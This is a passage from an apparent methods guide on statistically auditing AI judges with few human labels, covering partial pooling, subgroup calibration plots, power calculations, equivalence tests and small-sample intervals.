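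The variance between categories measures how much their true mean residuals differ. Suppose the overall mean residual is −0.04 and the variance between categories is 0.005. True values then typically lie within about 7 points of the average. One category has a mean residual of −0.20 from 10 labels, with a sampling variance of 0.02. The weight on its own mean is 0.005 / 0.025 = 0.2, so its pooled estimate is −0.04 + 0.2 × (−0.16), or about −0.07. The method treats most of the gap between −0.20 and −0.04 as noise. With the same mean, the estimate would be −0.13 from 50 labels and −0.17 from 200.

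If the assumptions hold, pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, and the typical error for a category with 10 labels falls from 14 points to 6. It also makes researchers less likely to report the most extreme of many noisy categories as a discovery.

Pooling reduces error on average across categories, but it can increase the error for a category that really is different. Suppose the true mean residual in this category is −0.20. Over repeated samples, the pooled estimates would average −0.07, so a correction based on them would leave 13 of the 20 points of error. The typical error is about as large as that of the raw mean, but the raw mean is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while the pooled estimate is nearly always too close to the overall average. At a true value of −0.30, pooling is worse, with a typical error of 21 points instead of 14. This is especially serious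 in a safety evaluation, because the judge is passing many more harmful outputs in this category than elsewhere.

The variance between categories is also hard to estimate when there are only a few. A simple method takes the variance of the observed category means and subtracts the part due to sampling. With six categories of 10 labels each and the variances above, the result is zero or negative about 45% of the time. The method then sets the variance to zero and gives every category the same estimate, although the true values differ. A Bayesian model avoids an estimate of exactly zero by averaging over plausible values of the variance, but its results depend heavily on the evaluator's prior assumptions about it.

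Partial pooling treats the categories as interchangeable before any labels are collected. If the evaluator has reason to expect trouble in one category, as Ren and colleagues' results suggest for manipulation, they should estimate it separately. For the others, they should report the raw mean and the number of labels next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can tell a category with good evidence of average error from one with hardly any evidence. They should also pool misses and false alarms separately. In the Microsoft data, pooling would hardly change the false-alarm rates, each of which rests on about 1,200 harmless responses, but it would move the four sensitivities a good part of the way toward their overall value of 48%.

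## Calibration plots by subgroup

A calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, shows the judge's error at each score. It can show whether the judge errs more at high scores than at low ones, which a group's mean residual cannot because it is a single number. The horizontal axis is the judge's score, expressed as the probability that people would pass the output. The vertical axis is the share of outputs with that score that people passed. Each group has its own curve.

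If the judge is well calibrated, people pass 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8, and the curve follows the diagonal. The vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal is the mean residual at each score. The judge is too generous where the curve is below the diagonal and too harsh where it is above. If the probabilities come from a calibration function, the evaluator should cross-fit it. The plotted pass rates need weights only if the evaluator chose items to label by something other than group or score, such as disagreement with a second judge.

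### Reading the curves

Here are the human pass rates for three invented groups:

| Judge's score | Calibrated group | Shifted group | Flat group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 70% | 65% |

The shifted group's curve runs parallel to the diagonal and 10 points below it. The judge overrates this group by the same amount at every score, so subtracting 10 points from the group's scores corrects the error.

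The flat group's curve has half the normal slope because the judge's scores are too extreme. The judge underrates the group's low-scoring outputs and overrates its high-scoring ones. If the outputs are spread evenly over the four scores, these errors cancel and the mean residual is zero. The mean residual test would not detect them, but an evaluator who kept only outputs with a score of 0.8 would find that people reject 35% of them. If the judge's scores contained no information about the group's outputs, the curve would be a horizontal line at the group's pass rate.

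The flat curve crosses the calibrated one at a score of 0.5. Below that score, outputs from the flat group are better than equally scored outputs from the calibrated group, and above it they are worse. When curves cross like this, it is wrong to say the judge favors one group overall. Even a consistent gap between curves does not prove favoritism if the groups' pass rates differ, as the section on tests showed.

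Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that the average distance between the curve and the diagonal is at least as large as the absolute value of the mean residual. It can be much larger. Suppose a judge scores half of the outputs in each of two groups at 0.25 and half at 0.75. In the first group, people pass 25% of the outputs scored 0.25 and 75% of those scored 0.75. In the second, they pass 75% of the outputs scored 0.25 and 25% of those scored 0.75. The mean residual is zero in both groups, but the average distance is zero in the first and 50 percentage points in the second.

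### What chance does to a binned plot

Most judges rarely give the same probability twice, so the usual plot groups the probabilities into bins, often ten, and shows one point per bin. With 200 labels, four groups and ten bins, each point is based on about five labels. With five labels, the observed pass rate can only be a multiple of 20%, and if the true rate is 50%, the observed rate misses it by 19 points on average. So even a perfectly calibrated judge's plot would zigzag around the diagonal.

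Small changes in the number of bins can also change the plot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes a binned plot in one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of the group's labels in the bin) × |human pass rate − mean judge score|

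Chance gaps above and below the diagonal cancel in the mean residual, but ECE ignores their sign, so every chance gap adds to it. The fewer labels a group has, the larger these gaps are. For a perfectly calibrated judge, ten equal-count bins and a true pass rate near 50%, the average ECE is:

| Labels in the group | Labels per bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 25 points |
| 50 | 5 | 19 points |
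| 200 | 20 | 9 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 3 points |

An evaluator comparing these four groups would conclude that the judge is worst on the smallest one, although it is equally good on all of them. If the scores are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the figure for 50 labels falls to about 15 points, because pass rates near 0% or 100% vary less.

Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues ran into this problem in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023). They trained models to detect skin cancer on a dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. The models seemed worse calibrated for dark-skinned people, but the difference vanished when the researchers cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one. Since a smaller test set also makes real differences harder to detect, they repeated the analysis on simulated data and confirmed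 that ECE itself rises as the sample shrinks. Evaluators of AI judges can make the same check by drawing many random subsets of the larger group, each the size of the smaller group, and comparing their ECEs with the smaller group's.

Smooth curves have the same bias. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) measured the average distance between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal for a model that predicts deaths after a heart attack. The distance was 1.3 percentage points when the model was tested on 500 patients and 0.44 when the same model was tested on 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 1.2 points on 500 patients, so nearly all of the 1.3 could be noise.

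Their most effective correction shrinks the whole error curve by one factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus sampling noise would produce the observed average. It reduced the two figures to 0.67 and 0.39 points. In simulations, it removed between half and two thirds of the false error for perfectly calibrated models, but sometimes overcorrected when the true error was larger. The smallest simulated samples had 250 observations, more than most evaluators have for a single group.

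The largest gap in any bin is even noisier than ECE. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, reports it because an average over bins can hide one badly miscalibrated region. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) similarly defines an AI judge's bias toward a group as its largest mean residual in any score band. The largest gap is nearly useless in a small sample. With ten bins of five labels each and a true pass rate of 50%, it averages 39 points by chance.

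*V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting a calibration curve on some labels and using other labels to measure how much the curve improves the scores. A badly fitted curve lowers rather than raises the estimated calibration error, so with few labels this method is more likely to miss a real problem than to report a false one.

### Choosing a plot for a small sample

Four kinds of plot avoid some or all of these problems. The label counts below are rough guides based on the width of the resulting intervals, not published thresholds.

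| Plot | Main assumption | Useful from about |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three equal-count bins | The error is similar throughout each bin | 50 labels per group |
| Isotonic curve | The human pass rate never falls as the score rises | 100 per group |
| Logistic curve | The relation is a straight line in log-odds | 50 per group for a shift, 100 to 200 for a slope |
| Cumulative plot | Few outputs have the same score | Several hundred per group |

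### A few wide bins

With 50 labels in a group, the evaluator sorts the outputs by judge score, splits them into three bins of about 17 and plots each bin's human pass rate against its mean score. At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% interval extends about 24 points either side of the estimate. The plot can therefore reveal only large errors, but the intervals make this limit obvious. Overly high and overly low scores in the same bin still cancel out.

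Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that equal-count bins give a less biased calibration error than equal-width bins. To choose the number of bins, they propose starting with two and adding one at a time until a bin has a lower pass rate than the bin with the next-lower scores, then using the last number before that happened. The rule assumes that true pass rates rise with the score, so any fall must be noise.

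Outputs with the same judge score should always stay in the same bin. Judges often give many outputs the same score, and if the software splits these outputs across bins, their order in the data file determines which ones land in which bin. If the file lists all passing outputs first, one bin could have a pass rate of 100% and the next 0%. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), which studied programs that detect fake images, found this problem to be worst in small subgroups. Correcting it cut every subgroup's measured calibration error by a factor of two to four.

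### Isotonic curves and consistency bands

Dimitriadis and colleagues determine the bins from the data using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Suppose six outputs, in order of judge score, have the human labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second label is higher than the third, so the procedure merges the two and gives both their average, 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth label, so it merges all three, with an average of 1/3. The result, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, never decreases, so the procedure stops. In the plot, each merged block is a flat segment.

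In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, these curves were closer to the truth than binned estimates at every sample size. But halving the error takes about eight times as many labels when scores are continuous, and four times as many when the judge uses only a few distinct scores. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that the curve is flat where the true pass rate falls as scores rise, so an evaluator can mistake a real reversal for a lack of information. With few labels, the curve also tends to start at 0% and end at 100%, because a handful of rejected outputs at the low end or accepted outputs at the high end form their own block.

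A consistency band shows how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance. To build one for a group, the evaluator

1. keeps the judge's scores for the group's labeled outputs,
2. invents a label for each output, with a probability of "pass" equal to its score,
3. fits an isotonic curve to the invented labels, and
4. repeats this about 1,000 times and, at each score, marks the range that contains the middle 90% of the curves.

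A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and is wider for smaller groups. A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve and shows which true pass rates are compatible with the data. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because the natural first question is whether a perfectly calibrated forecast could have produced the observed deviation. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that both kinds of band were generally accurate or slightly too wide.

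The 90% level applies at each score separately, so a calibrated judge's curve has more than a 10% chance of leaving the band somewhere. The method also assumes independent outputs, an assumption that fails when several responses answer the same prompt. If one group's curve leaves its band and another's stays inside, that does not show that the two groups differ. To test for a difference, the evaluator can use the earlier permutation test for calibration, with the gap between the two curves as the statistic.

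### Logistic curves with two numbers per group

A logistic curve uses far less flexibility. For each group, the evaluator fits

log-odds that people pass the output = intercept + slope × log-odds of the judge's score

A calibrated group has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, humans pass 75% of the outputs that the judge scores at 0.9 and 25% of those it scores at 0.1. With an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 1, the curve is 19 points below the diagonal at a score of 0.5 but only 10 points below it at 0.9. A constant shift in log-odds therefore does not look parallel to the diagonal on the plot.

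The curve is less noisy than separate bins because all of a group's labels are used to estimate only two numbers. If a judge is calibrated and its scores are well spread out, the 95% interval for the slope is about 0.4 to 1.6 with 50 labels and about 0.7 to 1.3 with 200. But the curve cannot show an error confined to the middle of the range or to one score. Plotting two or three wide bins over the logistic curve is a simple check for such errors.

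Even fewer labels can help when only one parameter needs estimating. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges in eight domains, such as mathematics, coding and summarization. Adjusting only the slope, using 16 labels from the domain in question, did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% when both an intercept and a slope were borrowed from another domain. The methods differ in both the source of the labels and the number of parameters, so either could contribute to the gap. The labels also came from answer keys and automatic checks rather than human raters.

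### Cumulative plots

A cumulative plot needs no bins or curve-fitting. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) describes a version for one group. The evaluator sorts the outputs by judge score, keeps a running total of their residuals, and divides it by the total number of outputs. The line is flat over score ranges where the judge is calibrated, rises where it is too harsh, and falls where it is too generous. Its final height is the group's mean residual. For the flat group in the first table, the line would climb to 5 points by the middle and fall back to zero, showing errors that cancel in the mean.

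With 50 labels, however, that hill would be indistinguishable from noise, because even a perfectly calibrated judge's line would typically have a maximum and minimum about 9 points apart. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* takes the difference between the maximum and minimum for each group and divides it by the noise expected for a calibrated judge. Without that division, small groups would again tend to look worst.

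*A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (Tygert, 2021) compares two groups, A and B, directly. The evaluator sorts all outputs by score and cuts the list wherever the group changes, so that blocks of A's outputs alternate with blocks of B's. The evaluator then compares each block's human pass rate with the average of the two neighboring blocks' rates, always subtracting B's rate from A's. The plot shows the running total of these differences, divided by the number of differences. Its slope over any range is the gap between the groups' pass rates at similar scores.

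A triangle at the start of the plot shows how far the line could drift by chance. For pass/fail labels, it extends 2/√n above and below zero, where n is the number of differences. If each group has 50 labels and similar scores, n is about 50 and the triangle extends 29 percentage points each way. With 400 labels per group, it extends 10. Tygert calls this limit conservative, but the paper's examples all have at least 800 observations per group.

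The method also requires every score to be unique. Tygert breaks ties by adding tiny random amounts to the scores, but this makes much of the order arbitrary for a judge that uses only about 20 distinct scores. Where possible, Tygert prefers to compare one group with the full set, as in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020).

### Judges with only a few possible scores

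Many judges return only a verdict or a rating from 1 to 5. A table of human pass rates for each judge level then contains everything a curve could show. For a pass/fail judge and 50 labels from each of two models, it might look like this, with exact 95% intervals:

| Judge's verdict | Human passes, model A | Human passes, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 27 of 30 (90%; 73% to 98%) | 21 of 30 (70%; 51% to 85%) |
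| Fail | 4 of 20 (20%; 6% to 44%) | 5 of 20 (25%; 9% to 49%) |

A pass seems less reliable for model B, while a fail is about equally reliable for both models. A judge with five levels would spread the same 50 labels over five rows, so the evaluator often has to merge neighboring levels, and should do so the same way for every group.

A rating of 4 out of 5 does not mean an 80% chance of passing, so a plot of pass rate against rating has no diagonal to compare with. The evaluator can compare the groups' pass rates at each rating, or first convert the ratings to probabilities with a calibration function. If people also rate from 1 to 5, the table can show the mean human rating for each judge rating. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* extends isotonic curves and consistency bands to such outcomes.

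*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted isotonic curves to ratings of this kind, matching each of three AI judges' scores for medical diagnoses to an expert panel's. The fit used 300 evaluations of AI diagnoses and 30 of diagnoses by hospital doctors. After the correction, the average gap between judges and experts was zero by construction, but only across the pooled set. Because the doctors' diagnoses had a tenth as many labels as the AI ones, the judges could still be too harsh or too generous toward them. The correction also raised the scores while the maximum stayed at 5, which narrowed their spread.

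### One plot, with and without its bands

Suppose a judge's scores cluster at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The evaluator has 60 labels each for models A and B and 15 for model C, divided equally among the three scores:

| Judge's score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.6 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.9 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
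| ECE | 2 points | 12 points | 20 points |

Without bands, the plot suggests a clear ranking. A's curve follows the diagonal and B's is too flat. C's starts 30 points above the diagonal, drops to 20 points below it and ends 10 points below it. The judge looks least trustworthy on C.

The 95% consistency bands show what a perfectly calibrated judge could produce:

| Judge's score | Band for A and B | Band for C |
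|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% to 50% | 0% to 80% |
| 0.6 | 40% to 80% | 20% to 100% |
| 0.9 | 75% to 100% | 60% to 100% |

All of C's points lie well inside its bands. Its ECE of 20 percentage points is also unremarkable, since a calibrated judge would average 15 with so few labels. The only point outside its band is B's 70% at a score of 0.9. That alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even if the judge is calibrated on all three models, there is a 16% chance that at least one of the nine points falls outside.

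A logistic curve makes better use of B's labels by combining the points at both ends. Its slope is 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.8. A likelihood-ratio test of whether the slope is 1 gives p = 0.005, or 0.014 after multiplying by three for the three models, so the judge's scores for B are probably too extreme. The mean residual test would have missed this because B's mean residual is only −2 points. We can conclude little about C from its labels, since its true pass rate at a score of 0.3 could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

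## How large a difference a small sample can detect

Intervals as wide as model C's are normal when each group has a few dozen labels or fewer. Before buying any labels, an evaluator can calculate how wide the intervals will be, and so which differences the sample could detect. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test detects with a stated power, here 80%.

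### From standard errors to label counts

At the 5% level, a mean residual is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true value is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, half of all samples give a smaller estimate, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors away:

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

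For one group, the standard error is √(V / n), where V is the variance of the residuals and n the number of labels. To detect a mean residual of size D, the evaluator therefore needs

n = 7.85 × V / D²

A difference between two separately drawn groups has twice the variance, so each group needs

n per group = 15.7 × V / D²

With pass/fail verdicts, every disagreement between the judge and the human raters has a squared residual of 1, so V is the disagreement rate minus the square of the mean residual. If the judge and the raters disagree on 20% of outputs and the mean residual is −5 percentage points, V is 0.2 − 0.0025, or about 0.2.

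This table gives minimum detectable differences in percentage points at that variance. Each of the last three columns changes one thing about the comparison of two models:

| Labels per model | One model's mean residual | Two models | Two models, same prompts | Two models, one of six pairs | Two models, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 44 | 16 |
| 50 | 18 | 25 | 21 | 31 | 11 |
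| 100 | 13 | 18 | 15 | 22 | 8 |
| 200 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 400 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Labels needed to detect 5 points | 628 | 1,256 | 879 | 1,938 | 251 |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many labels. A 5-point difference in judge error between two models could easily change their order on a leaderboard, but detecting it takes about 2,500 labels in total.

The same-prompts column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' residuals on a prompt. Pairing multiplies the required number of labels by one minus the correlation, so it reduces that number by 30% here and would not change it if the correlation were zero. The six-pairs column applies a Bonferroni correction for comparing every pair among four models. The correction raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.64, which increases the required number of labels by 54%.

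The disagreement rate is uncertain before the main study. If a pilot finds 10 disagreements in 50 labels, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, and detecting a 5-point difference could take anywhere from about 700 to 2,070 labels per model. Planning for the upper end is safer.

Readers can also apply the formula to published results, because the minimum detectable difference is about 1.43 times the half-width of a 95% interval. In Crayton's check on matched cases, the interval for the scorer's overstatement had a half-width of 4.1 points, so the check could reliably detect only overstatements of about 6 points or more.

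### When finer scores help

The continuous column assumes that people and the judge both score on a fine scale and that their residuals have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100. That gives a variance of 0.04, a fifth of the pass/fail figure, so the evaluator needs only a fifth as many labels. The actual reduction depends on how closely the scores agree.

Finer judge scores alone help much less. Suppose a calibrated judge gives half the outputs a 0.8 probability of passing and the other half 0.2. If the evaluator turns these into pass/fail verdicts, the judge disagrees with people 20% of the time and the residual variance is 0.20. Keeping the probabilities lowers the variance only to 0.16, because most of it comes from the human labels, which are still 0 or 1.

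A very small sample can be informative when scores are fine-grained and both systems respond to the same prompts. Arawjo constructed an example with 60 practice job interviews, for which a model wrote feedback under two different system prompts. A judge scored the feedback from 0 to 25, and its bias toward long text almost hid a true gain of 1.5 points for the shorter feedback. After a correction based on 15 labeled pairs, the estimated gain was 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The margin of error is only 3.6% of the scale, whereas 15 pass/fail labels for each of two separately sampled models would leave a margin of 32 percentage points. The data were synthetic, however, and the correction changed the conclusion in only about 63% of repeated draws.

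### Four times the labels, then sixteen

Checking whether the judge's error differs between long and short responses takes far more labels than checking whether the judge is wrong on average. The overall mean uses all n labels and has a variance of V / n. If half the responses are long, each half has n / 2 labels, so the difference between the two means has a variance of

V / (n / 2) + V / (n / 2) = 4V / n

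The standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall error, so detecting a difference as large as the overall error takes four times as many labels. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

| What the evaluator wants to detect | Total labels needed |
|---|---|
| Overall mean residual of 10 points | 157 |
| 10-point difference between long and short responses | 628 |
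| 5-point difference between long and short responses | 2,512 |

The difference in a judge's error between two groups of responses can realistically be smaller than its overall error. If a judge scores long responses 13 points too high and short ones 8 points too high, the overall error is about 10 points and the difference is 5. A sample just large enough to establish the overall error will usually be too small to detect the difference.

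Comparing groups of uneven size takes still more labels. If only 10% of the responses are long and the sample is random, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 1,740 labels instead of 628. The evaluator can avoid most of this increase by oversampling long responses. For rare harms, the difference a sample can detect depends on how many harmful outputs it contains, not on its total size.

Differences that depend on two features are even harder to detect. Suppose the evaluator asks whether the judge overrates long responses more when model A wrote them than when model B did. This compares two differences, each based on half the labels, so detecting it takes sixteen times as many labels as detecting an overall error of the same size.

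For a continuous feature such as length, regression uses the labels better than splitting the sample at the median and comparing the halves. If the residual changes linearly with log length, and log length is roughly normally distributed, the split has about the same effect as discarding a third of the labels.

### Are 50 to 200 labels per model enough?

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per model for the mean residual test. With pass/fail labels, 50 labels can detect a mean residual of 18 points, and 200 can detect one of 9 points. Their main experiment used reference scores from 0 to 100 instead. If those residuals have a standard deviation of 20 points, 50 labels can detect a mean residual of 8 points, and 200 can detect one of 4 points.

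The advice is adequate for finding a calibration function that has failed badly. The deliberately unhelpful system had a mean residual of −31 points, which even a few dozen pass/fail labels would usually reveal. But Landesberg and Narayan plan their evaluations around quality differences of about 2 points, and detecting a mean residual that small would take about 785 continuous labels per model. A model could therefore easily pass the recommended audit with an error larger than the differences the evaluation is meant to measure.

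Their own tests on the Chatbot Arena prompts may have used many more labels than they recommend. They report using reference scores for 25% of the prompts, or about 1,240 per system if they used the full set. At their corrected significance level, a sample of that size could detect an error of about 2 points. In that case, the three systems that passed met a much stricter test than 50 or even 200 labels would provide.

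In the coding experiment, where outcomes were pass/fail, GPT-4o-mini's programs had a mean residual of −6.5 points. Because the calibrated scores were nearly constant, the residual variance was close to the variance of the outcomes, about 0.15. At that variance, a 6.5-point error would be significant in about 22% of samples of 50 labels and 65% of samples of 200, and reaching 80% would take about 290 labels. The reported p-value of 0.006 corresponds to roughly 280 independent labels, which is above the top of the recommended range.

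These figures are for one model at a time. Comparing the judge's error between two models takes twice as many labels for each model, so 50 pass/fail labels per model can detect only differences of 25 points or more, and 200 can detect only differences of 13 points or more.

### Significant estimates that are too large

With a small sample, an evaluator can detect a real difference but greatly overestimate its size. Suppose the true difference in judge error between two models is 5 points, and the evaluator has 100 pass/fail labels for each. The standard error is 6.3 points, so the power is about 12%. A significant estimate must be at least 1.96 × 6.3 = 12.4 points, which is 2.5 times the true difference. The average significant estimate is about 15 points, or three times the true difference.

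| Labels per model | Power for a true difference of 5 points | Smallest significant estimate | Exaggeration, at least | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7% | 25 points | 5 times | 14% |
| 50 | 9% | 18 points | 3.5 times | 7% |
| 100 | 12% | 12 points | 2.5 times | 2% |
| 200 | 20% | 9 points | 1.8 times | 0.5% |
| 400 | 35% | 6 points | 1.2 times | under 0.1% |

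This exaggeration happens even if the evaluator samples at random and runs only one test, because estimates from small samples vary widely around the true value and only the largest ones pass the significance threshold. If the evaluator tests many models or categories and reports only the significant results, the report is more likely to consist mostly of exaggerated estimates.

The exaggeration matters when the evaluator uses the estimate to correct scores. If the judge's error differs by 5 points between the two models and the evaluator adjusts the gap by 15, a 5-point mistake becomes a 10-point mistake in the opposite direction. Reporting every estimate, significant or not, avoids selecting the exaggerated ones. Partial pooling also helps because it shrinks the noisiest estimates most. When one sample flags a difference, a fresh set of labels gives an unbiased estimate of it.

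Crayton estimated that the scorer overstated the effect by 4.3 points, just above the 4.1 needed for significance. If the true overstatement was much smaller than 4 points, only an estimate that exaggerated it could have been significant. The result is therefore better evidence that the scorer overstated the effect than it is of the size of the overstatement.

### "No significant difference" and equivalence tests

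With 100 labels per model, a test misses a true difference of 5 points 88% of the time. A nonsignificant result is therefore almost as likely when the difference is 5 points as when it is zero. If an evaluator initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, a nonsignificant result lowers the probability of a 5-point difference only from 50% to 48%. With 1,256 labels per model, the same result would lower it to 17%.

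In Fiedler's math results, the difference in J under Mistral Large was not significant, yet using shared error rates for the two models ranked them in the wrong order. The interval was so wide that the study could reliably detect only differences in J of about 0.19 or more.

A confidence interval shows which true differences are compatible with a nonsignificant result. If the observed difference between two models is zero, the 95% interval runs from −12 to +12 points with 100 labels per model and from −6 to +6 with 400.

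To claim that two models have nearly the same judge error, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. It reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the difference is too large unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator

1. chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter,
2. tests at the 5% level whether the true difference is below the positive margin,
3. tests at the 5% level whether it is above the negative margin, and
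4. concludes that the models are equivalent only if both tests are significant.

Running the two one-sided tests for equivalence is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test is one-sided. With 100 pass/fail labels per model and an observed difference of zero, the interval runs from −10.4 to +10.4 points, so the evaluator could not claim equivalence even within 10 points.

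If the true difference is zero, the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

n per group = 17.1 × V / margin²

For pass/fail labels, the required sample size is about 340 per model for a margin of 10 points and 1,370 for a margin of 5. With continuous scores and a residual standard deviation of 20 points, the figures are about 70 and 275.

The margin should depend on the decision the scores will support. If a 4-point lead would determine which model a company deploys, a 5-point difference in judge error is not negligible. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since any two models would count as equivalent under a wide enough margin.

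A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalence. With 4,000 labels per model, an observed difference of 3 points is clearly different from zero, but its 90% interval, 1.4 to 4.6, lies within a 5-point margin. The judge treats the models differently, but by too little to matter for a decision with that margin.

### What thousands of extra judge scores add

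Judge scores cost far less than human labels, so an evaluator might hope to gain power by grading more outputs with the judge. This works to some extent for estimating a model's average quality. Arawjo measures the gain in effective human labels, the number of labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / judge-scored outputs))

Here ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human labels. With ρ² of 0.36, 100 labels and 10,000 judge-scored outputs give 155 effective labels. Scoring a million outputs would raise that number only to 156.

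Arawjo checked the formula by simulating standard tests modified to use PPI++, the tuned correction from the first section. At ρ² = 0.4, using the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the least favorable case. The multiplier was about 2.3 at ρ² = 0.6, but as low as 1.06 at 0.2. Arawjo therefore advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. For pass/fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. Even at ρ² = 0.4, 30 labels and 300 judge scores are equivalent to only about 47 labels.

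Extra judge scores help much less when testing the judge's error, because the mean residual already uses the judge's score on every labeled output. Scores on other outputs can only correct for chance differences between the labeled sample and the full set, such as an unusually high share of outputs in the sample that the judge passed.

Suppose people pass half of all outputs, and the judge wrongly fails 20% of the good ones and wrongly passes 20% of the bad ones, which makes ρ² 0.36. The variances per label are:

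| Estimate | Without extra judge scores | With unlimited extra judge scores | Gain in effective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average quality | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.56 times |
| Judge's mean residual | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.25 times |

If the judge's error rates are 10% instead of 20%, the gains from extra scores are 2.8 times for average quality and only 1.1 times for the residual. A better judge therefore makes extra scores more useful for evaluating models but less useful for auditing the judge.

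This affects how to spend a budget. For estimating average quality, Landesberg and Narayan derive the best ratio of human labels to judge scores:

labels / judge scores = √(cost of a judge score / cost of a label) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance)

Calibration variance is the per-item noise from having few labels, and evaluation variance is the per-item noise from having few judge-scored outputs. In one example, a judge score costs about 6% as much as a reference label and the calibration variance is 0.45 times the evaluation variance, so it is best to label about 17% of the outputs. When the goal is to test the judge's error, nearly the whole budget should go to labels.

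### A correction can help when a test cannot

Judge scores are cheap and human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may have enough scores to detect a false gap between two models but too few labels to trace it to the judge. Suppose two models are equally good, but judge error raises one model's score by 5 points relative to the other's. With 5,000 judge scores per model, the false gap has a standard error of about 1 point, so it looks highly significant. A test of the judge's error with 100 human labels per model would detect this error only 12% of the time. An evaluator who corrects the scores only after a significant test would usually publish the false gap.

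Arawjo found a real case of this in 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the average score from six AI judges did (p = 0.0002). This happened even though the average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters in a labeled sample of 30 essays per topic. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

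A direct test with 30 labels per topic would probably have missed the 0.21-point difference in judge error between these two topics. If the residuals had a standard deviation of half a point, the test would detect that difference only about 37% of the time. But a corrected comparison of the essays' quality no longer found a difference between topics (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of essays to label, and the corrected test was significant in 5% of the repetitions, the rate expected when there is no real difference.

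The correction did not need to establish that the judge's error differed between topics. It worked because it included the uncertainty about that error in the result. In the 5,000-output example, correcting each model separately with its own 100 labels would leave a margin of about ±11 points around the corrected gap. That margin prevents a confident false claim, but it is too wide to distinguish models whose quality differs by only a few points.

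Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per group, and the accompanying software package, evalstats, reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels. These limits are meant to keep corrected tests and intervals reliable, not to ensure that a sample can detect differences in judge error between groups. With 30 pass/fail labels per model, the minimum detectable difference in judge error is still 32 points.

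### Intervals from a handful of errors

The power formulas assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed and that its standard error is accurate. Both assumptions can fail when the sample contains only a few judge errors. For an error rate, the usual normal interval is

error rate ± 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / n)

Wilson's interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single pass/fail rate, avoids the worst failures. Its center and half-width are

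center = (errors + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(errors × (n − errors) / n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

For 50 labels, the two methods give:

| Errors in 50 labels | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 2 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 5 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% |

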